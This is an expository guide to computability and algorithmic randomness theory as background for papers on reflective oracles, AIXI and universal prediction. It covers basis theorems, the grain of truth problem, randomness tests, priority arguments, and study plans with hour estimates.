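**Kreisel's basis theorem** says that the class has a limit computable member. By Kőnig's lemma, a node lies on an infinite path exactly when it has descendants at every level. A program can search for a level where a node has none, so a program with the halting oracle can decide which nodes lie on infinite paths and follow them from the root. By the limit lemma, the resulting path is limit computable. The backtracking search reaches such a path in the limit without using the halting oracle.

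By the **low basis theorem**, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972, the class has a low member. A set A is low if the halting problem for machines with oracle A is computable from the ordinary halting set. *Limit complexities revisited* (2008) gives a short proof, which goes through the pairs of an oracle machine and an input one at a time. If the current class has members with which the machine runs forever on that input, the proof keeps only those members, which again form a Π01 class. Otherwise the machine halts with every member, and the class stays as it is. The halting oracle can decide which case holds, because a program can confirm that a Π01 class is empty by finding a level of the tree without nodes. By compactness, some member remains after all the steps, and the oracle's decisions solve the halting problem for machines with that member as oracle.

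Soare's *Turing Computability* is the best place to learn this, because it has a whole part on trees and Π⁰₁ classes and introduces compactness before using it. Section 1.8 of Nies is shorter and suits a reader who can already prove Kőnig's lemma. Chapter 2 of Downey and Hirschfeldt suits a reader who already knows the material and wants to review it. Rogers's book came out five years before the low basis theorem, so it doesn't cover it.

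A reader can follow the search without any of these books. But the basis theorems give a stronger result than the papers state.

### What the low basis theorem adds

A path through the tree determines its oracle's answers to any precision, since the values at level k are within 2^(−k) of their limits. The low basis theorem therefore gives a reflective oracle that a program can estimate from a low set. This is a stronger property than limit computability, since the halting set is limit computable but not low. The statement "T outputs 1 with probability above q" is Σ2 for an arbitrary limit computable oracle and may be no simpler, but it is Δ2 for the oracle estimated from a low set, even when T may never halt.

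It is also easy to determine how much computational power a reflective oracle must have. Suppose we ask the oracle whether an ordinary program outputs 1 with probability above ½. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 and no if it outputs 0, and it gives some answer even if the program never halts. Therefore, any set that lets a program estimate the oracle also lets a program extend every partial computable function with values 0 and 1 to a total one. Sets with this power are said to have PA degree. The name refers to Peano arithmetic, because these are also the sets that compute a complete and consistent extension of its axioms. The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* gives both descriptions and notes that the halting set has PA degree but that not every set of PA degree computes the halting set. No computable set has PA degree, so no reflective oracle is estimable.

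Conversely, every set of PA degree computes a member of every non-empty Π01 class of this kind, including a path through the tree of partial oracles. So the sets from which a program can estimate some reflective oracle are exactly the sets of PA degree. The three papers on reflective oracles mention neither this result nor the low basis theorem, but Soare's part on Π01 classes covers what a reader needs to check both.

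Leonid Levin's neutral measures, from the 1970s, are the closest counterpart to reflective oracles in the older literature. A neutral measure is one for which every infinite sequence is random. Reimann and Slaman (2007), in *Probability Measures and Effective Randomness*, credit Levin with proving that they exist, and the usual proof, like the one for reflective oracles, finds a fixed point. Adam Day and Joseph Miller later proved that every set of PA degree computes a neutral measure. According to *Randomness and Semi-measures* (2013), the existence of neutral measures implies that some measures have no simplest description, meaning that no representation of the measure is computable from every other representation.

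Similarly, a machine with a reflective oracle can estimate the oracle's own answer probabilities. It takes a machine S that asks the oracle one question and repeats the answer, then finds S's cutoff by bisection. But the estimates must sometimes depend on chance, because if they were the same on every run, a machine could estimate the answer to a question about itself and do the opposite.

### Can a reflective oracle decide halting?

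Corollary 7 of Leike and colleagues, "Reflective Oracles are not Halting Oracles", is Corollary 7.8 in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. In the conference paper, it states that no machine T, whatever reflective oracle it uses, outputs 1 with probability above ½ for programs that halt and below ½ for programs that do not. Read literally, this is false, because a machine that runs the program and outputs 1 if it halts meets the condition without using the oracle. The proof requires T to output 0 with probability above ½ when the program never halts.

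With that repair, the proof works. Suppose T decides halting in this sense using a limit computable reflective oracle O. Asking O about T at p = ½ gives the right answer every time, so a machine with O can decide the halting set. By the limit lemma, the machine can compute O's answer probabilities to within ⅓. It computes the answer to the question about itself and does the opposite, which is a contradiction.

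Other reflective oracles do decide halting. Let N be a machine that never halts on any input. For each program number x, an oracle may place the cutoff for N outputting 1 on input x at 1 if program x halts and at 0 if it does not. The existence theorem allows any such choice, since N never produces an output that could contradict it. The corollary therefore rules out a single machine that decides halting with every reflective oracle, as well as any limit computable reflective oracle that decides halting.

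### From the oracle to a grain of truth

The grain of truth problem comes from a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. If players of a repeated game have priors that contain a grain of truth, update their beliefs, and respond optimally, they will eventually play nearly as in a Nash equilibrium.

Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose strategy g_t cooperates until step t or until someone defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any belief about such opponents is also one of these strategies. Leike and colleagues note that if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

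A reflective oracle yields a large class in three steps.

The class of strategies comes from listing all machines and using the oracle to complete each into a strategy. Even machines that sometimes run forever yield a strategy, so a program can list the whole class.

To get a mixture that belongs to the class of strategies it mixes, Wyeth and colleagues build a machine Q that uses the recursion theorem to obtain its own number. After history h, Q outputs action a with probability Σ w_π π(ha) / Q̄(h), where the sum runs over the strategies π with weights w_π. Q̄ is the oracle's completion of Q, which Q can estimate by bisection without running itself. Completion never lowers a probability, so multiplying by Q̄(h) gives Q̄(ha) ≥ Σ w_π π(ha). Q̄ therefore dominates every strategy in the class and belongs to it. This works even when the weights sum to less than one and a program can only approximate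 them from below.

**Best responses inside the class.** Suppose actions α and β have values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1, and let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability ½(V(α) − V(β) + 1). An agent can ask the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above ½, and take α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. If α is worth 0.7 and β 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the answer is yes. In a tie the probability is ½ and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are then optimal. Ties therefore cause no difficulty here, whereas they raise AIXI by a level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

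For a known repeated game, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. Leike and colleagues claimed this in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper neither constructed the right class nor gave a proof. In an unknown game, players who respond optimally to their priors may not converge to an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. With suitably dogmatic priors, the first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The first wins ⅔ of the rounds and the second ⅓, and neither ever tries anything better. Players who use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this, and they converge to an approximate equilibrium.

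The reflective class avoids John Nachbar's impossibility theorems, which seem to forbid such a class, because it breaks one of their conditions. The condition is that for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy whose every move the randomising strategy makes with at least some fixed positive probability. The reflective class contains a strategy that at step t queries the oracle about what machine t would do and then does the opposite, so it eventually makes a different move from every deterministic strategy in the class.

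The weak point is the assumption that all players share one oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the players play it. The oracle thus determines which equilibrium they play, something a theory of learning should explain. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to justify for people, and suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

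### Agents that predict themselves

In all these papers, the agent predicts its observations but chooses its actions separately. The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) has beliefs about whole universes that contain it, and it predicts its own actions along with its observations.

This changes which choices count as rational. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. An agent that treats its action as independent of its opponent's will defect, whatever it expects the opponent to do. An agent that predicts both actions together sees its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate, so it cooperates. Decision theorists call the first kind of reasoning causal and the second evidential, and they still dispute which is correct. Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria for evidential agents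 and prove that their agents converge to a subjective version of these equilibria if the prior contains a grain of truth.

They use reflective oracles to obtain that grain of truth for a prior over a class that includes all computable universes. They also introduce a "reflective universal inductor", which, judging by its name, is a version of Solomonoff's predictor for worlds that may consult the predictor. A reader should check its definition against the 2025 definition of a reflective oracle before carrying over any theorem.

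The paper runs to about 200 pages, with proofs on pages 100 to 166, and takes more preparation to read than the others. Readers need both proofs above and the idea that two programs share information if a joint description is shorter than two separate ones. Li and Vitányi cover this idea under symmetry of information, a topic missing from the reading list for semimeasures. The introduction and the sections on equilibria assume the grain of truth, so a reader can study them before learning about oracles.

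Wyeth and colleagues study a simpler case, Self-AIXI, which chooses each action assuming that its later actions will follow its own self-model. Earlier work assumed that the resulting policy belongs to the class the agent has beliefs about, but did not give an example of such a class. Reflective oracles provide one. A technical condition on the agent's behavior after histories it would not itself produce remains unproved.

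### What Wyeth and colleagues leave open

Wyeth and colleagues ask how central reflective oracles are among possible solutions to the grain of truth problem, and whether the solution is in some sense unique. They also leave unclear how to run Thompson sampling with weights that sum to less than one. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the completed weights might not sum to one.

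Every estimable measure belongs to the class of every reflective oracle, and another of their questions is whether any other measure does. The methods of this section appear to show that none does.

Suppose that ν belongs to the class of each reflective oracle, and let E be the set of all true statements of the form "ν(x) > p" or "ν(x) < p". A program with access to any path A through the tree of partial oracles can estimate the oracle, use that to estimate the cutoffs, and use those to estimate ν. It can therefore list E.

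Now suppose that no program can list E without an oracle. We go through the oracle machines one at a time, and for each we consider the statements it lists with every path in the current class. By compactness, a program can list these statements without an oracle, so they are not exactly the statements in E. If one of them is outside E, the machine doesn't list E with any path in the class. Otherwise, some statement in E is missing from the machine's list for at least one path. We keep only the paths for which it is missing, and these form a non-empty Π01 class. Some path survives all the steps, and no machine lists E with that path as its oracle, which is a contradiction. A program can therefore list E without an oracle, so ν is estimable.

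## Randomness, degrees and priority arguments: what to read and what to leave

The books by Nies, by Downey and Hirschfeldt, and by Soare (1987) total 1,725 numbered pages. Of these, the five agent papers in the audit cite only the first chapter of Nies, and a newcomer can leave nearly all the rest for later, except a short part on randomness. That part is needed for a question about universal prediction on which an edition of Li and Vitányi's book contains a false proof.

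### Tests for randomness

A fair coin produces any particular infinite sequence with probability zero, so probability alone cannot separate a typical sequence from "all zeros". Per Martin-Löf solved this in 1966 with statistical tests. A test is a program that lists, for each n, a set Uₙ of strings. The probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses begins with a string in Uₙ must be at most 2^(−n). A sequence fails the test if, for every n, it begins with a string in Uₙ. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test.

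For example, let Uₙ contain the strings of length 3n that have a zero at positions 3, 6, 9, …, 3n. These are 2^(2n) of the 2^(3n) strings of that length, so their probability is 2^(−n). Every sequence with a zero at every third position fails this test.

One test can replace all the others. A program can list all tests if it cuts off any list that is about to exceed its probability limit. Let Uₙ be the union of set n + 1 of the first test, set n + 2 of the second, and so on. Their probabilities add up to at most 2^(−n), and a sequence that fails any test also fails this one. Coin tosses therefore produce a random sequence with probability one.

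The definition works for any computable measure μ in place of the fair coin. Saarinen (2025) proves in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* that a computable sequence can be random for μ only if μ gives that one sequence positive probability.

### Random means incompressible

Claus-Peter Schnorr's theorem links these tests to prefix complexity K. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin exactly when there is a constant c such that K(x) ≥ |x| − c for every initial part x of the sequence, where |x| is the length of x.

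Suppose first that no such c exists. Let U_c be the set of strings with K(x) < |x| − c. A program can list U_c because it can approximate K from above. Each x in U_c has probability 2^(−|x|), which is less than 2^(−c) · 2^(−K(x)). The numbers 2^(−K(x)) sum to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality, so U_c has probability at most 2^(−c). The sets U_c therefore form a test, which the sequence fails.

Suppose a sequence fails some test. We can rewrite each list so that no string in it extends another. For every n ≥ 1 and every x in U₂ₙ, we request a code word of length |x| − n, which is 95 bits for a 100-bit string in U₁₀. The requests for one n use at most 2ⁿ · 2^(−2n) = 2^(−n) of the available code space, so the total is at most 1. By the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, some prefix machine has code words of all the requested lengths, so K(x) ≤ |x| − n plus a constant that doesn't depend on n or x. The sequence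 begins with a string from U₂ₙ for every n, so no constant c satisfies K(x) ≥ |x| − c for all its initial segments x.

Prefix complexity matters here because, with plain complexity, a string's length can carry some of the information in the string, so no infinite sequence would count as random.

### Does the universal mixture converge on every random sequence?

Leonid Levin described randomness in a third way, using Solomonoff's prior M. A sequence is random for μ exactly when some constant c satisfies M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for all its initial parts x. Because M dominates μ, M(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every string, so the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays between w and c on a random sequence.

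A predictor's log loss on a bit is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives from dominance that, on every sequence, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most a constant. By Levin's inequality, on a random sequence the total loss of the true μ also exceeds that of M by at most a constant.

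The predictions of M converge to those of μ with probability one. Theorem 5.2.2 in the second edition of Li and Vitányi (1997) makes the stronger claim that they converge on every random sequence. Hutter (2003), in the two-page *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether this "textbook result" was true. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, call the book's proof erroneous, along with one in a 2000 article by Vitányi and Li. A reader with another edition should check which of the two claims its theorem makes.

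The gap in the reasoning is that a bounded ratio need not converge. If M(x)/μ(x) alternated between ½ and 1, M would forever switch between giving the next bit twice the probability that μ gives it and giving it half. This happens with probability zero, because the μ-weighted average of the ratio after the next bit is never more than its current value, and non-negative quantities with this property (supermartingales) converge with probability one. But there can be exceptional sequences, and some of them are random.

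Hutter and Muchnik construct such a sequence α for the fair coin one bit at a time. If x is the string of the first n−1 bits, the nth bit is 0 when M(x0) ≤ 2^(−n) and 1 otherwise. In the second case M(x1) < 2^(−n), because M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x) ≤ 2^(−n+1). So M(x) ≤ 2^(−|x|) for every prefix x of α, and α is random by Levin's criterion.

They then build a universal semimeasure that fails on α. Let ν spread its probability evenly over the sequences to the left of α, meaning those that have a 0 at the first place where they differ from it. A program can approximate ν from below because its approximations to α only move to the right. Wherever α continues with 0 and then 1, ν gives the 0 probability 1. The mixture (8/9)ν + (1/9)M is universal, and it gives the 0 a probability of at least ⅔ at each of these places. Such places make up a quarter of the positions in α, and the correct probability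 is always ½.

That mixture gives a suspiciously large weight to one odd hypothesis. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, prove that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence. They first give a short proof of a weaker result, that M's probabilities for 0 and 1 cannot both converge to ½ along α:

1. Let ν(x) = M(x) if x has a 1 only where the rule for α allows one, and ν(x) = 0 otherwise. A program can approximate ν from below, so the mixture contains ν with some weight v.
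2. Along α, ν(x) = M(x), so ν keeps the same share v of the mixture forever.
3. Wherever α has a 0, ν gives a 1 probability zero and agrees with M about the 0. The mixture's two probabilities therefore sum to at most 1 − v · M(1 | x).
4. If the fair coin has weight w, its share along α is at least w, because M(x) ≤ 2^(−|x|). So M(1 | x) is at least w/2, and the sum is at most 1 − vw/2 at each of the infinitely many zeros.

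With v = w = 2^(−20), the guaranteed shortfall is 2^(−41), or about 5 × 10^(−13). It never goes away unless M is normalised, but it is too small to notice in practice.

The full theorem is that M's probability for the bit that occurs does not converge to ½. The proof requires incompressibility because it assumes convergence and uses it to describe α in fewer bits than a random sequence allows. The theorem concerns M without normalisation and does not settle whether the normalised predictions of some mixture converge. Normalising would not produce convergence in Hutter and Muchnik's example, since it would only raise the ⅔.

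Saarinen's thesis restates Lattimore and Hutter's 2013 theorem for every universal semimeasure, but their proof excludes semimeasures that dominate all the others without being mixtures, and they list that case as an open question. Hutter offers 100 euros for a universal semimeasure that converges on all random sequences, and a winner would have to be one of the excluded semimeasures. Saarinen's own contribution extends the convergence failures from the fair coin to computable measures that keep the probability of each next bit away from 0 and 1 by a fixed margin.

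Two results partly restore convergence on random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik build a lower semicomputable semimeasure W that converges to μ on every μ-random sequence, for every computable measure μ. They replace each semimeasure in the mixture with a trimmed version that becomes zero on long strings unless the original is a measure. W still dominates every computable measure, so Solomonoff's theorem holds for it, but it is not universal and nobody has a general bound on how fast it converges. Lattimore and Hutter credit Kenshi Miyabe with the second result, that every universal semimeasure converges on every 2-random sequence, meaning one that passes even the randomness tests that use a halting oracle. The sequence α is not 2-random, because a machine with that oracle can compute it.

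Convergence does not imply randomness either. For every universal semimeasure, there are a computable μ and a sequence that is not random for μ such that the ratio of the semimeasure's predictions to μ's still converges to 1 on that sequence. Sterkenburg also notes that any two universal predictors of Solomonoff's type give predictions that do not converge to each other on some sequences.

None of this affects the papers on agents, whose learning results hold in expectation or with probability one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* mentions the failure on random sequences and still uses convergence with probability one.

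Chapters 2 and 3 of Nies give the background needed to follow the dispute in detail, covering prefix complexity, tests, Schnorr's theorem and stronger notions such as 2-randomness. Chapters 3 and 6 of Downey and Hirschfeldt cover the same ground and are the better choice for Hutter and Muchnik's other proof, which uses supermartingales, because Nies doesn't cover betting strategies until chapter 7. Both books concentrate on the fair-coin measure. Section 4.5 of Li and Vitányi covers Levin's criterion for other measures.

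### What the rest of the randomness books study

Much of the remaining material asks how an infinite sequence behaves as an oracle, or how far it falls short of being random.

**K-triviality.** A set A, written as a sequence of bits, is K-trivial if its first n bits are never harder to describe than the number n, up to a constant. K-triviality is the opposite of randomness. Every computable set is K-trivial, and Robert Solovay found in the 1970s that some noncomputable sets are too.

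A set is low for randomness if every random sequence remains random when the set is used as an oracle. Nies proved that these are exactly the K-trivial sets, one of the main theorems of his chapter 5. Lowness for randomness is stronger than lowness in the sense of the low basis theorem.

A set A is **jump traceable** if some program without an oracle lists, for each e, at most h(e) candidates for the output of the e-th machine with oracle A on input e, where h is a computable function. If that machine halts on input e, its output must be among the candidates.

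Algorithmic dimension measures the density of information in a sequence, as the lower limit of K(x)/|x| over its initial segments x. A random sequence has dimension 1, and inserting a zero after every bit of it gives a sequence of dimension ½.

The agent papers need none of this because they classify functions of finite strings and histories, not single infinite sequences. Wyeth and colleagues describe computability theory as only a "conceptual tool" for a problem in game theory.

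### Post's problem and a finite-injury construction

In 1944 every known c.e. set was either computable or as hard as the halting set, and Post asked whether any lie in between. Friedberg and Muchnik answered yes by building two c.e. sets, neither computable from the other. (Albert Muchnik was the father of the Andrej Muchnik who worked with Hutter.) Both sets lie in between, because a computable set is computable from any set, and every c.e. set is computable from one as hard as the halting set.

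The construction is a program that lists both sets while meeting an infinite series of requirements. Half of them say "program e with oracle B does not decide A", and the other half exchange A and B. To meet one requirement alone, the program does the following:

1. It picks a number x, called the witness, and keeps it out of A for now.
2. It runs program e on x, with the numbers listed in B so far as the oracle, and waits for the answer "x is not in A".
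3. If that answer comes, it puts x into A, which makes the answer wrong. It also tries to keep every number that program e asked about and did not find in B out of B from then on, so that the wrong answer stands.

If program e never returns the answer, x stays out of A and e fails to compute A correctly on x, so the requirement still holds.

Requirements conflict when one needs a number kept out of B and another needs it put in. The solution is to rank them. A requirement may act even when this disrupts lower-ranked ones, which then start again with new, larger witnesses. Suppose requirement 3 has made program 7 answer wrongly about the witness 12, and the computation relied on 9 not being in B. If requirement 2 later puts 9 into B, program 7 may change its answer. This is called an "injury" to requirement 3, which starts again with a witness larger than any number the construction has used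 so far, say 61.

Requirement 0 acts at most once, and nothing can injure it. Requirement 1 acts at most twice, once before an injury and once after. In general, requirement k acts at most 2^k times, because the requirements above it act at most 1 + 2 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 times in total. Requirement 10 may need 1,024 attempts, but it eventually succeeds.

The backtracking search for a reflective oracle uses the same kind of bookkeeping, in which a program without an oracle revises each choice finitely often. Priority arguments add a ranking of the requirements. The proof is in chapter 10 of Rogers, chapter VII of Soare's 1987 book and chapter 7 of his 2016 book, which is the easiest of the three for a reader of the hierarchy chapters. Working through the proof takes an evening or two. The later chapters of the 1987 book treat constructions in which higher requirements may injure a lower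 one infinitely often. They are far harder and aren't needed for the agent papers.

### Games against the universal prior

A close relative of the priority method has recently produced results about universal prediction. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences in which a computable pattern fixes only some of the bits, such as those where every second bit repeats the one before. They ask how large M's errors on the fixed bits can be. If the whole sequence is computable, M's total error is at most about k ln 2, where k is the length of a program that computes the sequence.

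The proofs use a game between Alice and Bob, who take turns forever. Alice assigns weights to strings, with a total of at most 1, and Bob maintains a semimeasure B. Both may only raise their numbers. Alice wins if the sum of (weight/B)^γ over the prefixes of some infinite sequence exceeds a fixed limit.

For every γ above 1, Bob has a computable strategy that wins for a suitable limit. Let Alice's weight on x be the current approximation to M's probability of x followed by the bit that the pattern forbids. Bob's numbers then converge to a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which M dominates, so his win bounds the sum of M's errors, each raised to the power γ. As in a priority construction, a program builds an object step by step against an opponent whose next move it cannot predict.

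With γ = 2, the sum of squared errors on the fixed bits is finite, so the errors tend to zero. The bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. It grows only polynomially for classification, where the fixed bits are labels that a program computes within a set time limit. With γ = 1 there is no such bound. For some computable pattern and infinitely many lengths N, the errors in some string of length N add up to at least a constant times log N/(log log N)².

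Leike and Hutter's proof that the conditional prior is not lower semicomputable relies on a theorem about repeated bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also caution that this theorem defines M differently from the way they do, and they think it holds for some dominating semimeasures but not all. Readers should therefore apply Leike and Hutter's result only to the M it was proved for, the output distribution of a universal monotone machine. The published proof that normalised predictions do converge on repeated bits relied on a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public version of it, but their own bounds prove the convergence and give a rate.

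### Four more subjects that can wait

A truth-table reduction is an oracle computation that fixes all its questions, and its output for every pattern of answers, before consulting the oracle. Rogers covers these reductions in chapter 8. The agent papers instead use many-one reductions, which are simpler, and general oracle machines, which are more flexible. But truth-table reductions matter for facts that depend on the choice of universal machine. Hutter and Muchnik mention that the set of pairs (x, n) with K(x) ≤ n is truth-table complete for some universal machines and not for others.

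The c.e. sets form a lattice under inclusion, with union and intersection as its operations. Rogers's chapter 12 introduces it, and Soare's 1987 book goes much further. This is the clearest topic to skip, because the papers compare sets by difficulty and never by inclusion.

A noncomputable set has minimal degree if everything computable from it is either computable or just as hard as the set itself. Soare's 2016 book has a part on such sets. They are of no use for reflective oracles, because a program can estimate a reflective oracle only from a set of PA degree, and no set of PA degree is minimal. Every set of PA degree computes a random sequence, because the sequences with K(x) ≥ |x| − 1 for all initial segments x form a non-empty Π⁰₁ class. The even-numbered bits of a random sequence are not computable and do not compute the odd-numbered bits, so they lie strictly between the computable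 sets and the original set.

The analytical hierarchy, the subject of Rogers's chapter 16, allows "there exists" and "for all" to range over infinite sets and functions. The papers avoid it when they define an agent's optimal value, even though "some policy is worth more than q" is a statement about functions, because they build the value from finite lifetimes. With finitely many actions and observations, a finite lifetime leaves only finitely many plans to compare. The hierarchy may become necessary if an agent's utility depends on an entire infinite history and is not continuous.

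### The case for reading them anyway

The audit supports only a small part of the argument that the detours are worth taking for the practice with oracle constructions. The proof of the low basis theorem and the argument at the end of the previous section both deal with one oracle machine at a time. Soare's 2016 chapter on oracle constructions, just before the one on finite injury, teaches that skill in its simplest form. The priority method does not appear in the agent papers.

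Leike and Hutter leave open whether the Δ3 bound for knowledge-seeking policies can be improved and whether BayesExp is limit computable, and they expect the answer to both to be no. They also ask whether the lower bounds for the restricted prior hold for every universal machine, and they expect that they do. The first two questions need reductions like those in their papers, while the third may need the games or the truth-table results.

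A better argument for studying degree theory is that it answers questions about reflective oracles that the papers do not address. For example, no single one of Friedberg and Muchnik's sets, which are easier than the halting set, is enough to estimate a reflective oracle. If a program can estimate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to within ¼ by consulting a c.e. set A, then a program can also decide the halting problem by consulting A.

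1. For each program n, the recursion theorem supplies a program e that waits for n to halt. If n halts at step t, e estimates O's probability of a yes to the question "does e output 1 with probability above ½?", using only the members of A listed within t steps. If the estimate takes longer than t steps, e runs forever. Otherwise e outputs 0 if the estimate is at least ½, and 1 if it is lower.
2. To decide whether n halts, a machine with oracle A looks for a stage s at which the same estimate finishes within s steps and every answer it used about A is already correct.
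3. Suppose n halted at some later step t. Program e would then get the same estimate and do the opposite. But O has to answer yes with certainty if e outputs 1, and no with certainty if e outputs 0, so the estimate would be wrong by at least ½.
4. Program n therefore halts by step s or never.

Any c.e. set of PA degree computes the halting set. This is a special case of Marat Arslanov's completeness criterion, which is proved in Soare's 1987 book. K-trivial sets therefore cannot have PA degree, because each is computable from a c.e. set that does not compute the halting set. By a theorem of Frank Stephan, a Martin-Löf random sequence has PA degree only if it computes the halting set, and coin tosses produce such a sequence with probability zero. The low basis theorem does provide low sets from which a program can estimate a reflective oracle. These sets do not compute the halting set, so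 they cannot be c.e.

| Detour | Where to read it | Research question for which it is the main road |
|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf and stronger randomness | Nies 2–3; Downey and Hirschfeldt 3, 6 and 7 | On which individual sequences do universal predictions converge? |
| K-triviality, lowness and jump traceability | Nies 5 and 8; Downey and Hirschfeldt 11 and 14 | Which oracles give no help in detecting patterns in random data? |
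| Algorithmic dimension | Downey and Hirschfeldt 13 | How well can anyone predict data that are only partly random? |
| Degrees and the priority method | Rogers 10 and 13; Soare (1987) VII onwards; Soare (2016) 7 | Do versions of AIXI built on different universal machines have the same Turing degree? |
| Truth-table degrees | Rogers 8 | Which results about priors depend on the universal machine? |
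| Lattice of c.e. sets | Rogers 12; Soare (1987) X | None about agents so far |
| Minimal degrees | Soare (2016), part III | None about agents so far |
| Analytical hierarchy | Rogers 16; Nies 9 | How hard is optimal choice when utility is not continuous? |

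## Reading plans for three kinds of reader

### The guides that already exist

Hutter's reading order, on *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page*, starts with Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. Hopcroft, Motwani and Ullman's textbook comes next because its material is assumed by Li and Vitányi's book, which prepares the reader for Hutter's 2005 book. The 2024 book is a "prequel and sequel" to the 2005 one, so its background chapters fit before Li and Vitányi's book and its chapters on later results fit after the 2005 book.

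The reading order leaves out Rogers, Soare, Nies, and Downey and Hirschfeldt. A reader who follows it will understand the definition of AIXI but will probably reach Leike and Hutter's papers without having proved Post's theorem or the limit lemma. Hutter wrote the page for students who want to understand intelligence and do research on general AI, and for most of them that gap matters little.

Hutter recommends Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), to students too impatient to follow the whole reading order. Legg gives a less technical introduction than Hutter's own because he found that non-mathematicians had trouble with the existing accounts. Chapter 2 goes from Bayes' rule to AIXI in 32 pages. Legg assumes calculus, linear algebra, basic probability and the halting problem, and says that measure theory would help but is not essential.

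Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an ideal agent is, have written other guides. One from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has changed little since 2015.

| Guide | Computability | AIXI | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page* | Hopcroft, Motwani and Ullman | Hutter's 2005 and 2024 books | Fixed |
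| Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI’s Research* | Boolos and colleagues, *Computability and Logic*, chapters 1–4 | Legg and Hutter's paper on universal intelligence | Basics first, then one topic |
| *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* | Goldreich, *Computational Complexity*, chapters 1, 2, 5 and 10 | Hutter's 2005 book or his paper of 2000, with Leike's thesis as a bonus | By subject |
| *AIXI Agent foundations* | Assumed | Hutter's paper of 2000, or either book | None |

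The guides differ most on how much computability theory a newcomer needs. Soares's four chapters end with the halting problem, before the book defines c.e. sets. Goldreich's book is mainly about what programs can do with limited time and memory, but the papers on AIXI's place in the hierarchy don't cover those limits. Neither choice prepares a reader for a proof that some policy is Δ3.

They also disagree about Hutter's 2005 book. Hutter's reading order leads up to it, while Soares thinks the paper by Legg and Hutter is probably enough for MIRI's purposes. Both can be right, since a reader who only needs to know what AIXI is can stop at the paper, but checking Leike and Hutter's proofs requires the book.

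In a discussion of the *MIRI research guide*, Soares explains that he kept only prerequisites "directly necessary" for MIRI's current research. An earlier MIRI list was less strict and included both Sipser and Cutland. The plans below also include only what is necessary, but for different papers, so they contain more computability theory than his guide.

Soares's guide also quotes Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher who found the introductory class in every area of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. He tells newcomers to learn enough to understand all fixed-point theorems. The advice about fixed points suits readers of the papers on reflective oracles, which depend on Kleene's recursion theorem and Kakutani's theorem. The basis theorems for Π01 classes are an exception to his preference for introductory classes, because they usually come in a later course.

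### Where the hours come from

University courses give the best available figures for study time. The University of Edinburgh's *Logic, Computability and Incompleteness* takes 200 hours in 2025/26. Lectures account for 22 of them and directed or independent study for 174, so a student studies about eight hours for each hour of lecture. The University of Gothenburg's *Reading list* (2025) sets Sipser's textbook for a course worth 7.5 European credits, which is about 190 to 225 hours of work at 25 to 30 hours per credit.

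If such a course covers about 200 textbook pages, each page takes an hour, exercises included. That page count is an assumption, and the following rates are estimates based on it:

- one hour a page for explanatory books (Legg, Sipser, Weber and the 2024 book by Hutter and colleagues);
- two hours a page for dense ones (Soare, Li and Vitányi, Hutter's 2005 book and Leike's thesis);
- four hours a page for a research paper whose proofs the reader reconstructs;
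- half the usual rate where most of the material is familiar.

People who study alone rarely report their hours, but one report supports the last rate. In *Book Review*, his account of reading *Computability and Logic*, Soares says he skimmed much of the computability because he already knew it.

The hours in the tables could easily be wrong by half in either direction, and page counts marked "about" are also estimates. Section numbers for Li and Vitányi follow the third edition. Eight hours a week is a realistic pace for someone with a job.

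### A machine learning researcher without logic

This reader programs well and knows reinforcement learning, so the agents are the easy part. The short version of the plan ends with Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on AIXI.

| Stage | Reading | Pages | Exercises | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legg, chapter 2 | 32 | Find AIXI's first action by hand for a mixture of two environments and a lifetime of two steps | 15 |
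| 2 | Sipser, chapters 3–5 and section 6.1 | About 90 | Ten for each chapter, half of them reductions | 90 |
| 3 | Weber on the s-m-n theorem, Turing reductions, the hierarchy and the limit lemma | About 50 | Classify ten sets; prove the limit lemma from memory | 50 |
| 4 | Li and Vitányi, 4.5.1–4.5.2 | About 15 | Build the universal mixture and prove dominance with the book shut | 30 |
| 5 | Leike and Hutter (2015) on AIXI | 10 | Work through the proof of Theorem 14 for the policy "always take α" | 40 |
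| | Short version | | | 225 |
| 6 | Hutter and colleagues, chapters 6–8 | About 80 | Rewrite each definition of value in Leike and Hutter's notation | 40 |
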